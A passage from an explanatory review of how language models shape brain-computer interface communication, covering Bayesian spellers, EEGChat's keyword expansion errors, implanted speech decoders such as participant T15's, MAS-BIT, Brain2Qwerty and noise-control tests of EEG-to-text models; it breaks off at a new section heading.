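A language model can help a speller in a second way, by changing how much evidence the decoder needs for each key. Parthasarathy and colleagues' simulated speller combines the model's prediction with the EEG using Bayes' rule:

P(key | EEG, text so far) ∝ P(key | text so far) × P(EEG | key)

The first term on the right is the prior, the probability that the user wants this key given the text so far. The second term measures how well the EEG fits that choice. The speller keeps flashing until one key's combined probability reaches 95% or time runs out.

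If a letter has a prior probability of 80%, the EEG evidence must favour it over the alternatives by a factor of about 5 to raise that probability to 95%. If the prior is 0.1%, the factor is about 19,000. Evidence from separate flashes multiplies, so the unlikely letter needs roughly six times as many flashes. Using the prior makes ordinary text faster to type and unusual text slower, even when the user ignores every suggestion. ChatBCI doesn't use a prior in this way, and every letter takes the same time.

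Parthasarathy and colleagues used EEG recordings from 78 healthy people to simulate typing the whole Declaration of Independence, 7,892 characters. They compared 14 language models with an imaginary one that always predicts the right word. With a classifier trained on each person's own EEG, some of the average rates were:

| Source of suggestions | Bits per minute |
|---|---|
| None (letters only, random flashing order) | 51.93 |
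| RoBERTa | 59.01 |
| Older word-completion method | 63.59 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 75.10 |
| GPT-2 | 75.31 |
| Perfect prediction | 78.21 |

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, did as well as the far larger LLaMA 3.3, and perfect prediction would have been only 4% faster. The classifier mattered more. When the researchers trained it on other people's EEG, the rate with GPT-2 fell to 59.75 bits per minute. They conclude that the main limit on these spellers is now the brain signal rather than the language model.

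That conclusion seems right for a speller that suggests one word at a time, but the test text probably makes the models look better than they would be in daily use. The Declaration of Independence is among the most widely reproduced texts in English, so the models had very likely seen it many times in training. They could not have memorised a user's private conversations, so the gap between GPT-2 and perfect prediction may be wider there, and a stronger model that knows the context may help more.

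The limit also doesn't apply to phrases, because "perfect prediction" in this simulation still means one selection per word. Two of ChatBCI's improvisers matched or beat the limit because a few of their suggestions contained several words, such as "and the future". A better model could raise speeds further by offering longer options that users are willing to accept. The simulation can't measure this because its simulated users accept only one exact text.

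Evidence from people with ALS suggests the prior has a modest influence on individual letters. Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) summarises an analysis by Gorenshtein and colleagues, who used 25 language models to re-decode 3,373 P300 selections made by 47 people with ALS. On average, the language model accounted for 8.6% of the shift in the probabilities, and the EEG for the rest. In 4.4% of selections, the combined system picked the right character where decoding the EEG alone would have given the wrong one.

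These figures are reassuring about letter selection, but they don't measure how much a model shapes a message when it also writes the options. If a user picks "Give me water" from a list, the EEG may have determined the selection almost entirely, even though the model wrote every word.

### When the message isn't on the list

Suppose a friend asks "How are you feeling?" and a speller offers "Fine", "Tired" and "In pain", but the user feels lonely. At ChatBCI's speed, selecting any of the three suggestions takes 25 seconds. Spelling "lonely" takes six selections, or almost two and a half minutes, if all six are correct. At the 78% accuracy that ChatBCI's participants had when spelling letter by letter, the chance of that is about 23%, and each mistake adds more selections.

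Word completion makes spelling faster. If "lonely" appears after the user has typed L and O, the word takes three selections, or about 74 seconds. That is still three times as long as selecting "Tired", which may be close enough to the truth that the user might reasonably choose it. The friend would then have no reason to suspect that the list lacked a more accurate answer.

Users who cannot spell words letter by letter have fewer alternatives when none of the system's options fit. EEGChat offers six keywords at a time, and a user who doesn't like any of them can ask for more. Each new list takes another selection, and the user cannot know whether the right keyword will ever appear.

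Training a model on messages typical of people with ALS should help it suggest messages about common needs such as water, pain or a change of position. It may help less with jokes or opinions about the news, and might even push those options off the list. Someone who relies on the system could end up talking mostly about their care because those are the phrases it offers. This is a prediction about long-term use, so a short test with healthy volunteers cannot confirm it or rule it out.

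There are good reasons to offer suggestions even when they don't match the user's exact words. ChatBCI and ChatBCI-Assist both keep the letters on the screen, so users can refuse every suggestion and spell what they want. People also settle for approximate wording in ordinary speech, and exact wording hardly matters when asking for a glass of water. Someone who has been taking ten minutes to write a sentence may be delighted to get a similar one in two minutes.

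Keeping the letters is therefore essential, but the effort of spelling still pushes users toward the offered options. A user can spell "lonely", but most people will choose an option that is close to what they mean if one is available. The extra effort is easier to justify for a medical decision or a message to a partner than for small talk, so the user should decide when an approximate option is good enough.

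The existing BCI data do not show how often users settle for what is on the list. EEGChat's users picked one of the first two keywords about half the time, perhaps because the model put the best ones first or because users took the first acceptable one. Showing the same keywords in random order would help separate these explanations. In a stronger test, participants would write down what they want to say before seeing any options, then receive different lists for the same question. If their final messages move away from what they wrote and towards the listed options, the suggestions are changing what people say.

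## How a selected option becomes a full sentence

EEGChat, which Meunier and colleagues presented in 2024 as the first conversational BAI, uses one language model to write the keywords and a second to expand the keyword the user picks into a sentence. The listener hears that sentence as the user's own words, including any mistakes the second model makes.

### From question to spoken answer

In one of EEGChat's test calls, a volunteer had to book a table for five at a pizzeria on Monday at 1 pm, under the name Anna. Each turn of the call went through the same steps:

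1. EEGChat records the other person for eight seconds and sends the recording to a Google service that transcribes it. If the transcription fails, EEGChat asks the person to repeat the question.
2. GPT-3.5 receives the question and returns twelve keywords and a category, such as NAME, NUMBER or YESNO. The prompt asks for keywords that are short and as different as possible, so a list with "yes" should also include "no".
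3. If the knowledge base, a stored list of personal details, has entries for that category, the software shows those instead. In the trial it held names and addresses that the volunteers needed for their calls.
4. The screen shows six keywords and four fixed commands, and the decoder identifies the user's choice from code-modulated potentials in the EEG.
5. A version of GPT-3 writes a sentence from the keyword, the question and earlier parts of the conversation.
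6. A synthetic voice speaks the sentence.

When the pizzeria asked how many people were coming, the volunteer selected "5", and the voice said "For 5 people."

The fixed commands are for turns when no keyword fits. "More" shows the other six keywords. "None" makes the voice say that the user cannot answer the question right now. "Finished" makes it say thank you and goodbye, then ends the call. "Correction" produces the sentence "I am sorry, I misspoke earlier."

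EEGChat has no separate approval step between writing a sentence and speaking it. The user can select "Correction" only on the next turn, after the other person has heard the sentence and replied.

### What happened in the calls

The five volunteers made 30 simulated calls, with an experimenter on the other end. The volunteer with the slowest selections made both of the calls that failed. The pizzeria call ended on its first turn with an unintended "Finished", and in the other call the fitness studio booked a trainer called Laura when the task was to book Felix. Successful calls took 8.68 utterances on average.

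Completing 28 of 30 calls with scalp electrodes is impressive, but a call could count as a success despite serious errors. In one, the volunteer had to book a café table for four people next Sunday. The keywords included "Sunday", but the voice said "Sunday, January 2nd", and the café replied that this was too far in advance. The volunteer used "Correction" and tried again, but the voice gave the same date. Later the voice said "It's going to be just me", although the decoder had identified "4" as the number of guests.

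The volunteer corrected that too, but then the café had the wrong name. "I misspoke earlier" doesn't indicate which detail is wrong, so the experimenter had to ask about the time, the number of people and the day before getting to the name. The call took 20 utterances. Across all 30 calls, the voice apologised for misspeaking 19 times, including ten times in this volunteer's calls.

Some of these errors came from the decoder and some from the sentence generator. A better decoder would not have helped with "just me", because the keyword was already right, or with an ambiguous keyword. For example, two volunteers called the same doctor's practice, and the decoder identified "Appointment" for both. One sentence was "I want to make an appointment", and the other was "I have an appointment. Can I have the address?" A longer option, such as "Make an appointment", would have prevented the confusion,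 but users would have more to read.

The experimenter also helped by patiently asking follow-up questions. One volunteer wanted a table at 8 pm, but the twelve keywords ran from 8 am to 7 pm, so the volunteer had to select "None". The experimenter asked whether the table was for lunch or dinner and then offered 7, 8 or 9 o'clock, which put "8:00" on the next list. Bookings suit this kind of correction because the person taking one asks for each detail and often reads the details back. A wrong answer is less likely to be corrected when a friend asks for an opinion, because the friend will usually believe it.

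In the survey afterwards, all five volunteers agreed that the keywords included what they wanted to answer. Only three agreed that the generated sentences matched what they wanted to express, and two indicated that the sentences contained details they did not want.

### How the sentence generator was chosen

Meunier and colleagues had compared five versions of the generator before the trial. Two relied on a prompt alone. The other three used GPT-3 models trained further on small-talk conversations written for learners of English. Each training example contained a question, sometimes a few earlier exchanges, some keywords and the answer. Software had extracted the keywords from the answer, so the model learned to rebuild an answer from its keywords. Where the software missed a negation, the researchers added it, because the model might otherwise have learned to turn "fish" into "I do not like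 fish."

Online participants tested the five versions by answering questions about topics such as hobbies. They wrote each answer twice, once in full and once as keywords only. One version then expanded the keywords, and the participant rated how well the result expressed what they meant, from 1 ("Wrong") to 5 ("Perfect"). This gave 2,455 usable ratings.

The best version averaged 4.62. It was trained on the smallest set, 330 conversations that three students spent 30 hours checking and editing, and it did better than a version trained on all 890.

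Participants who gave less than a perfect rating also chose the type of error. Meunier and colleagues multiplied each rating by a weight for that type. The examples below are invented and assume that the user meant "I'd like a table for four on Sunday":

| Error | Example | Weight | A rating of 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different | "Could we have a table for four on Sunday?" | 1 | 4 |
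| Too brief | "Four, Sunday." | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Missed details | "I'd like a table on Sunday." | 2/3 | 2.7 |
| Added details | "I'd like a table for four on Sunday, outside." | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wrong information | "I'd like a table for two on Sunday." | 0.25 | 1 |
| Totally different | "Do you deliver?" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The same version came out on top with these weights, and it became EEGChat's sentence generator.

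The designers chose the weights by judgment, but it makes sense to penalise an added detail more than a missing one. A restaurant will ask for the number of guests if the sentence leaves it out, but if the sentence includes a number the user never gave, the restaurant will write it down without asking. In one call, the voice asked for a taxi to the airport, although none of the keywords on the screen mentioned an airport and the volunteer wanted to go somewhere else. Meunier and colleagues also worry that a generator that adds information can make users express views they don't hold.

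But leaving out "I'm allergic to nuts" is far more dangerous than adding "please", so a system for daily use would need to weigh errors by their consequences as well as their type.

The comparison also suggests where added details come from. For one version, the researchers used fewer keywords per answer to make the model more creative, and added details were its most common type of error. This is as one would expect, because a model learns to make up facts if the answers in its training data contain facts that are missing from the keywords. One prompt included the instruction "Do not add any additional details", yet the version that used it still made a substantial number of these errors.

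The average of 4.62 probably overstates how well expansion works in EEGChat. The online participants wrote their own keywords and could use several, while an EEGChat user picks a single keyword that a model wrote. But GPT-3 is old, and a current model would be unlikely to turn "4" into "just me" and would more reliably follow an instruction not to add details. It would still have to guess what "Appointment" meant, or write a sentence that left the meaning open.

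For many questions, it is safest to add almost nothing to the selected keyword. EEGChat often said just "Monday" or "Anna Mayer", and these answers worked well on the phone. When the answer is a name, a number or a date, the software could speak only the keyword. Full sentences matter more when the user opens a conversation or asks for something, because the listener would otherwise have to work out the request from a single word.

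### How much of the message comes from the model

A choice among ten options carries at most 3.32 bits. If English text carries roughly one bit per character, a 40-character sentence contains about 40 bits. On these figures, the user supplies at most about 8% of the information in the sentence, and the model supplies the rest.

This overstates the model's share, because the question already makes some answers much more likely than others. A more careful version uses H, the average uncertainty in bits:

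H(sentence | context) = H(keyword | context) + H(sentence | keyword, context)

The equation holds if the sentence determines the keyword. The first term on the right is the user's contribution, which is at most 3.32 bits for one selection. The second is the uncertainty the model must still resolve once it has the keyword. Suppose the question reduces the uncertainty about the sentence from 40 bits to 15. The model then supplies almost 12 of the 15 bits, or 78%.

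Most of those bits may go to harmless choices of phrasing, but others change what the user is committed to. If the date could have been any Sunday in the coming year, choosing January 2nd took log₂52 ≈ 5.7 bits, more than the user could convey in the whole selection. The total number of bits shows how much the model had to fill in, but it is a poor measure of how much control the user has lost, because somebody still has to check whether the model filled in wording or facts.

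One remedy is to ask the user for more input. In *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026) studied how a model expands abbreviations in which the user enters only the first letter of most words. They describe the abbreviation as a compressed signal from which the model reconstructs the message. For example, "h-w-t-g-o-a-p" can stand for "he wanted to go out and play". These seven letters carry up to 33 bits, ten times as much as one choice in EEGChat, and they constrain every word of the sentence. But they do not determine it, because they also fit "how we think governs our actual perception".

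Lacosse and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro abbreviations of short sentences and asked for five possible expansions of each. Another language model judged whether any of the five had the intended meaning. When the prompt also described the scene and the speaker's emotion and purpose, the success rate reached 88% on computer-generated sentences. It reached 73% on the opening lines of real conversations about photographs, about twice the rate without context.

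Accuracy would probably be lower than 88% in real use. The researchers generated the test sentences from the same emotions and purposes they then gave to Gemini, whereas a working system would have to find these out or guess them. Even with this information, all five candidates were wrong in about one case in eight. When the researchers withheld the purpose, the emotion and how explicit the speaker was being, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

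Typing an abbreviation also takes time. At the speed of the P300 speller ChatBCI, the seven-letter abbreviation of "he wanted to go out and play" would take almost three minutes, compared with over eleven minutes for all 28 characters. EEGChat needs only one selection, which took its volunteers between 2 and 10 seconds on average. A design between these two could add a second selection to settle whether the user wanted to make, change or cancel an appointment. This would take a few more seconds and remove the most important guess.

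*MindChat* instead lets the user choose between finished sentences. Choosing a sentence conveys no more information than choosing a keyword, but it lets the user reject a wrong date or an invented destination.

### Does ordinary speech work the same way?

Meunier and colleagues' comparison with ordinary speech is most relevant when a language model expands a selected option into a full sentence. If people's words are their own even when they choose them automatically, perhaps a sentence the model writes for them can be theirs too.

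Research on speech gives this defence some support. In the standard account, a speaker first forms a message, then puts it into words while checking them against the message. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) argue in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* that the message is often vaguer than this account assumes, and that people learn what they mean partly by hearing themselves say it.

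The evidence comes from an experiment in which 78 people named the colours of printed words while wearing headphones that blocked the sound of their own voice. Sometimes a participant said the Swedish word for "green" but heard a recording of themselves saying the similar-sounding word for "gray", or the other way round. When the recording was well timed, participants detected about a third of the swaps. In 85% of the undetected cases, they believed they had said the word they heard.

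This suggests that people can accept words as their own even when they didn't choose them. That is reassuring for a BAI but equally worrying, because users might also accept a generated sentence that differs from what they meant.

More encouragingly, in 46% of the undetected cases, participants thought they themselves had said the wrong word, and either corrected it or gave the right answer when asked. Having just seen the correct colour on the screen helped them recognise the mistake. A BAI user who knows that four people are coming can check a sentence in a similar way, but someone with only a rough idea of what to say has less to compare it with.

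The analogy is weakest on the source of the details. A speaker booking for four people knows the number, so the process that picks the words can use it, though it may still make mistakes. EEGChat's generator has only the keyword and the transcript, so when it adds a date or a destination, nothing the user knows has influenced the choice. The defence works for phrasing but not for facts or opinions, and a language model can easily produce both in the same sentence.

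Speakers can also stop themselves in the middle of a word. After "It's going to be just me", the café asked for a name. The volunteer had to select "Correction" and wait for the café to ask again before giving the number a second time.

A personalised model might be more like the user's own automatic processes. Meunier and colleagues suggest training the generator on the user's past messages. *I, Robot?* describes the closest thing to a test of this. Its lead author, who has a speech impairment and types to communicate, trained a model on seven months of his conversations. He then used its suggestions for three months, without a BCI.

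At its best, the model supplied most of a message without changing what he meant. When he explained his research to someone in a mixture of Spanish and English, he typed only 8 of the 25 words, and the message described his work accurately. The share of words that a model writes is therefore a poor measure of whose message it is. On another occasion, he accepted an ending to a sentence that was accurate but that he had not originally intended, as people do in conversation when someone else finishes their sentence well.

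But he accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, about 2%. During a rushed couple of hours at an airport, he rejected all 130. Rejecting a suggestion only meant typing on, and he types about 31 words a minute without help. His experience shows that even a model trained on someone's own words usually fails to predict what they want to say next. EEGChat's user gives the model a keyword to work from, but can't ignore the result as easily.

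### Work since EEGChat

Most later research on BAIs has focused on the brain signal. *Exploring Artificial Neural Network Models for c-VEP Decoding*, from the University of Vienna, where EEGChat was developed, compared five neural networks for identifying the selected keyword. Small, simple networks worked well, and training them first on other people's EEG improved accuracy. Žák and Grosse-Wentrup's auditory version would also change only how the user selects a keyword, not the expansion step.

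*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) uses brain signals after the model has produced an output. The researchers recorded people's EEG as they evaluated the outputs and used these reactions as feedback to the model. They report that the outputs then matched users' preferences better. A signal like this could one day help a BAI detect that a sentence does not say what the user meant, although a user can prefer one output to another without having meant it.

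Some people with ALS already use language models to compose messages. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has used the chatbot Grok to draft replies on the social network X, according to Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan*. Smith can type his own text with the implant, so he uses expansion for speed, whereas EEGChat's intended users would depend on expansion to produce a full sentence.

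Evidence is still missing for those users with aphasia. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Conversational Brain-AI Interface in Aphasic Patients* (June 2024), Mueller described a plan to test the Vienna system with people who have aphasia and to improve it using feedback from those who had partly recovered and could communicate efficiently. They could explain what was wrong with a sentence, but they also need the system least. No results seem to have been published.

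Mueller writes that users can operate the system with an eye tracker or a mouse as well as an EEG cap. Many people with aphasia can move a mouse, so researchers could use one to test whether expanding keywords into sentences helps them, before dealing with errors in reading brain signals. If participants first chose a picture of what they wanted to say, researchers could compare each spoken sentence with the picture.

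The closest evidence comes from tools without a BCI. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, eleven people with aphasia evaluated four AI prototypes with features such as grammar help, error correction and visual ways to check a message. Other projects have different aims. *Hybrid EEG–Driven Brain–Computer Interface* (Hossain, 2025) proposes a language-model assistant for practising language, which would use EEG to track mental effort and adjust exercise difficulty.

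Decoding meaning directly from the brain would avoid the list of keywords. UT Austin's *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* describes a decoder that turns brain activity into continuous text while someone follows a story. It still worked when the researchers altered healthy participants' data to imitate the brain damage in aphasia, and they planned to test it next in people with aphasia. But following a story is a different task from forming a message. A decoder that recovers the gist of a thought would also still need a language model to put it into words.

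## How language models are used in decoding attempted speech

EEGChat's sentence generator builds a whole sentence from one keyword. An implant in the part of the brain that controls speech movements gives a language model much more information, because the user tries to say every word. The model then mainly helps determine which of several similar-sounding sentences the user was trying to say. Casey Harrell (participant T15), whose speech is very hard to understand because of ALS, uses such a system as his main way of communicating.

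### From neural activity to a sentence

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* and its published peer-review file describe how Harrell's system works:

1. **Features.** Every 20 milliseconds, software takes two measurements from each of 256 electrodes: how often the voltage crosses a threshold, which indicates that nearby neurons are firing, and how much power the signal has in the frequency range of those spikes.
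2. **Phonemes.** Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the recent measurements into probabilities for 41 possibilities. These are the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) of American English, silence, and a "blank" that stands for no new sound.
3. **Words.** An n-gram model helps the software find the most probable sequence of words, drawn from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on the screen while Harrell is still speaking.
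4. **Candidates.** When he finishes, the software processes the whole recording again with a larger n-gram model and keeps the 100 most probable word sequences.
5. **Rescoring.** A large language model scores these candidates, and the system displays the best one. A synthetic version of Harrell's earlier voice can read it aloud.

At Harrell's average speed, a word takes about a second, so the network produces around 13 sets of probabilities per word. For "goat", the most probable outputs might be G, G, blank, OH, OH, blank, T. The software merges the repeats and drops the blanks, which leaves the three sounds of the word.

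An n-gram model estimates how likely a word is from the few words before it, based on counts in a large collection of text. A 5-gram model, for example, uses the previous four words. A large language model can use the whole sentence, but it is too slow to score every possibility. With 125,000 words to choose from, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-word sequences. The n-gram model narrows these down to 100 with little computation.

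The first words appear within about a quarter of a second. With the newest decoder, the final version appears a median of 1.8 seconds after Harrell stops speaking, and the language models account for almost all of that wait. For sentences of 20 words or more, the median wait is over five seconds.

### Combining the signal with the language model

The system looks for the word sequence W with the highest value of

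P(signal | W) × P(W)

Some P300 spellers apply this rule to single keys, and here it is extended to whole sentences. The first factor measures how well W fits the brain signal, and the second is the language model's prior probability for W.

Suppose a user tries to say "Can you bring in the goat?" The words "goat" and "coat" differ only in their first sound, and people make both sounds with the same tongue movement. The neural activity fits "goat" three times as well as "coat", but the language model rates the sentence with "coat" as 20 times as likely. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "coat" is

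(1 × 20) / (1 × 20 + 3 × 1) = 20/23 ≈ 87%

So the system writes "coat", even though the brain signal pointed to the right word. If both ratios are accurate, this choice is sensible because it will be right in 87 of 100 such cases. But all 13 mistakes affect people who meant the rarer word. The 20-to-1 ratio also comes from other people's text, so it is a poor estimate for someone who keeps goats.

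Context can correct this. According to the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Harrell's system has passed his recent sentences to the language model since day 361 after the operation. If the last few sentences were about goats, the ratio in favour of "coat" might fall to 2 to 1. "Goat" would then be the more likely word, with a probability of 60%.

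Designers can also adjust how much the language model counts. Speech decoders usually work with logarithms and give the language model a weight α:

score(W) = log P(signal | W) + α log P(W)

In the original example, "goat" scores highest if α is below about 0.37. A low weight protects unusual words but leaves more of the decoder's mistakes in ordinary words uncorrected. Designers normally pick the value that gives the fewest errors on a set of test sentences, which favours people whose speech resembles those sentences.

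Some words, such as "time" and "thyme", consist of the same phonemes. Every phoneme decoder gives them the same score regardless of the signal, so the choice between them depends entirely on the language model.

### Participant T15's results

Harrell received his implant in 2023, and the results published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 cover almost two years. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. His previous options allowed 6.8 words a minute through people trained to understand his speech and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. His carers need about 20 minutes each day to connect and start the system, and he can then use it for up to 19 hours without their help.

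Press reports give his accuracy as both 99% and 92%. Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026), a press release, includes both figures, which come from different tasks. The US National Institutes of Health give a third, 79%, in NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). All of them are correct:

| Figure | What Harrell was doing | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Repeating sentences from a screen with his voice, at 30.6 words a minute | Words decoded correctly |
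| 96.5% | Repeating sentences silently, at 49.7 words a minute | Words decoded correctly |
| 92% | Saying what he wanted in daily life | Sentences he rated at least "mostly correct", including those he had corrected |
| 79% | The same | Sentences he rated correct or mostly correct without correcting them |
| 53% | The same | Sentences that were exactly right at first |

The 53% figure is the best measure of how often the decoder alone got a whole sentence right. Harrell counted even "cat" instead of "cats" as an error. He rated a sentence "mostly correct" if at least about two-thirds of its words were right, though he says most longer sentences with this rating are 85 to 95% right.

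The gap between 99% and 53% arises partly because Harrell's sentences averaged almost 11 words, and one wrong word keeps a sentence from being perfect. If each word had an independent 96.5% chance of being right, about 68% of sentences of that length would be perfect. The actual share was lower, so the decoder probably made more errors per word at home than in the copy task. The likely reasons are that Harrell talked about whatever he liked, was sometimes tired, and used an older decoder for most of the period. The researchers also acknowledge that conversation was less consistently accurate than prompted speech.

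Harrell noticed that the system decodes sentences of "about three words or less" less accurately, and explained that "the decoder will work much better with more context". This follows from the formula. In a ten-word sentence, nine clear words help the language model identify the tenth. If someone says only "no", the model has little besides the previous conversation to help it distinguish "no" from "now" or "know". Longer sentences are still less likely to be decoded perfectly, because they contain more words that can go wrong. The longest sentence the system decoded perfectly had 215 words.

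The weakness with short sentences matters because one wrong word can change the whole message in sentences like "stop", "not yet" and "no, left". But Harrell suspects that most of his completely incorrect sentences came instead from his attempts to get one exact word right. If so, the ratings slightly understate how well the system handles ordinary conversation.

### Rescoring, rewriting and direct generation

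Rescoring only ranks existing candidates, so the large language model can't recover "Can you bring in the goat?" if that sentence isn't among the 100 listed. The same limit prevents it from changing the sentence to "Could you get my jacket?", as it might if it could rewrite freely.

This limit doesn't prevent fluent mistakes, because the n-gram model has already filled the list with plausible English. For example, Harrell rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct", but the sentence is grammatical and a listener can't tell which words are wrong.

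Some newer systems give the language model more freedom. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) present a decoder called BIT in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*. They trained its neural network on 98 hours of recordings from people and 269 hours from monkeys, mostly without labels, before training it to recognize phonemes. They then tried three ways of producing sentences.

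The first was a cascade like Harrell's, with phonemes, a 5-gram model and rescoring. The second used several cascades, trained from different random starting points, and a language model that merged their sentences. Merging is closer to rewriting, but the language model can compare several readings of the same recording. The third was end-to-end decoding, in which the neural network passes its internal representation of the brain activity straight to a language model, which writes the sentence token by token. The language model isn't limited to a list of candidates, so it can output anything it is able to write.

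End-to-end decoding is attractive mainly because engineers can train the whole system to get the final sentence right. In a cascade, they train each stage separately, and more accurate phonemes don't always lead to more accurate words. The language model in BIT had only 1.5 billion parameters, and smaller models generally did better than larger ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the task requires knowledge of English but not advanced reasoning, and because there is little brain data to train on.

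Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-BIT*, built on this work with three "agents". One writes a draft from the neural network's internal representation, and another writes a draft from the phoneme probabilities. The third, the arbiter, receives both drafts and the internal representation and writes the final sentence. All three are the same language model, each with a different small set of trained adjustments.

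The experts send their drafts to the arbiter as weighted mixtures of likely words, so an expert can pass on both "goat" and "coat" when either is likely. Sending plain text instead raised the word error rate by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. A single agent with access to both kinds of input did worse still, by 2.5 to 3.1 points.

The public benchmarks for these systems use recordings of Harrell and another participant, T12, who attempted to say sentences from a screen. The word error rates were:

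| System | How it produces the sentence | T12 | T15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIT, end-to-end | A language model writes it directly | 15.67% | 11.06% |
| MAS-BIT | Two agents write drafts, a third writes the result | 6.93% | 3.61% |
| BIT, cascade | N-gram search and rescoring | 6.35% | 4.06% |
| BIT, merged cascades | A language model merges several results | 5.10% | 1.76% |

End-to-end decoding is therefore almost as accurate as a single cascade, but merging several cascades is still more accurate. MAS-BIT's clearest advantage is that it needed 13 to 31 gigabytes of main memory, compared with more than 320 for a cascade the researchers rebuilt. It was also about 1.8 times as fast. That could help someone like Harrell, whose system fills a wheeled rack with four computers.

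So far MAS-BIT has only worked on existing recordings. It needs the complete recording of a sentence before it can start, whereas Harrell sees words appear as he speaks and can notice problems early.

An arbiter that writes sentences freely could also be guessing likely words rather than decoding them from the brain recording. On the validation recordings, the arbiter produced exactly the right sentence in 80 cases in which both drafts were wrong. In 62 of these, at least one correct word was missing from both drafts. When the researchers removed the arbiter's direct neural input, it got none of those 62 sentences right. Replacing that input with one from a different sentence of the same length had the same effect. So the arbiter was using the brain recording to find the missing words, though its knowledge of English probably helped.

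### Brain2Qwerty: decoding without an implant

Brain2Qwerty v2, which Meta announced in June 2026, applies similar methods to recordings from outside the head, but decodes typing instead of speech. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The participants, whom The Decoder describes as healthy volunteers, typed 22,000 sentences in total.

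The average word error rate was 39%. For the best participant it was 22%, and about half of that person's sentences had at most one wrong word. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports the average as 61% word accuracy, compared with 8% for other non-invasive methods. This is a large improvement, but an error in every two or three words still makes conversation difficult. In Harrell's copy task, the decoder got fewer than one word in 25 wrong.

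InfoQ (2026) describes three modules. An encoder predicts characters from the brain signal, an aligner groups them into words, and a language model generates the final text. *Myovox* (2026), a paper on decoding speech from facial muscles, gives a breakdown of the word error rate:

- 55% with the encoder alone
- 43% with an n-gram model
- 39% with the fine-tuned language model

The large language model thus improved on a much simpler one by only four points. *Myovox* also notes that the large model can reduce character accuracy, because it generates a new sentence instead of choosing among existing ones. If the encoder reads most of "goat" correctly and the language model writes "jacket", the word is wrong either way, but more of its characters are now wrong.

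Most of the remaining errors probably come from poor signal quality, so additional recordings may help more than a better language model. Zhang, Levy and colleagues found that each doubling of the amount of data brought a similar gain in accuracy. They don't show how far this trend continues.

It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to people with paralysis, who could only attempt the finger movements that the volunteers made. Conventional MEG scanners are large machines in magnetically shielded rooms, so even a perfect decoder could not yet be used at home.

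### Does the text depend on the brain signal?

A language model can produce fluent text even from meaningless input. Researchers can test whether the text comes from the brain signal by replacing the recordings with random noise, or by shuffling them so that each sentence is paired with the recording for a different one. If the scores stay the same, the text isn't coming from the brain signal.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, ran this test on a well-known method for turning EEG into text. The method passes EEG features for each word to a language model, which is meant to reproduce the sentence. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. Jo and colleagues trained one version on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each on both. They repeated the experiment with three language models.

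They also examined teacher forcing, in which the evaluation software gives the model the correct previous words, instead of the model's own, each time it predicts the next word. This is a standard way to train language models, but it makes a test far too easy. A model that receives "It's not a particularly" has a fair chance of predicting "good" without any EEG, and a real user's device would not have the correct words to supply.

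The table shows BLEU-1 scores, which roughly measure the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence. In each case, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same kind of input:

| Language model | Teacher forcing | EEG | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Yes | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| BART | No | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| T5 | Yes | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| T5 | No | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Models scored as well with noise as with EEG in almost every comparison. Without teacher forcing, T5 scored about a point higher with EEG, but such a small difference is weak evidence that it was decoding anything from the brain. The output generated this way had little to do with the text. For a review calling a film neither particularly good nor monstrous, the version trained on EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The version trained on noise also wrote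 a biography, about someone who had studied at the University of Virginia.

These results show that the models' scores came from the language model and the test procedure. EEG may still contain information about language. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) notes that several prominent systems still depend on teacher forcing, and that their output without it is too poor to assess.

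Shuffled recordings can be a better control than noise. A decoder trained on real brain activity may fail on random numbers because they are so unlike its training data. A recording from another sentence resembles the training data, so if accuracy drops, the match between recording and sentence must have mattered. The MAS-BIT researchers ran this kind of test by swapping recordings.

Even then, information can leak through the timing. Some decoders receive the recording in windows that researchers align with each word or keystroke, and the spacing of the windows may reveal how long a word is. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG signal with a synthetic one that kept the same windows. Brain2Qwerty's character accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, compared with 3.45% for guessing. Timing therefore explains very little of its performance,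 although it did matter for decoders that identify whole words. The test seems to have used the first version of Brain2Qwerty, so it doesn't show how much v2's language model contributes.

According to the peer-review file for Harrell's system, the decoder sometimes detected speech when he had fallen asleep and produced nonsense "sentences". This was an accidental version of the noise test. The decoder's normal output clearly depends on what he is trying to say, since it could not match 99% of the words shown on a screen by decoding noise. But these errors show that even a very good decoder can turn unrelated brain activity into words if it wrongly detects speech.

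A decoder can also pass all these tests and still take individual words from the language model. In the goat example, swapping the recording would change most of the sentence, so the system would pass, but "coat" would still come from the language model. To find such words, researchers would have to compare the output word by word, with and without the language model.

### What word error rate misses

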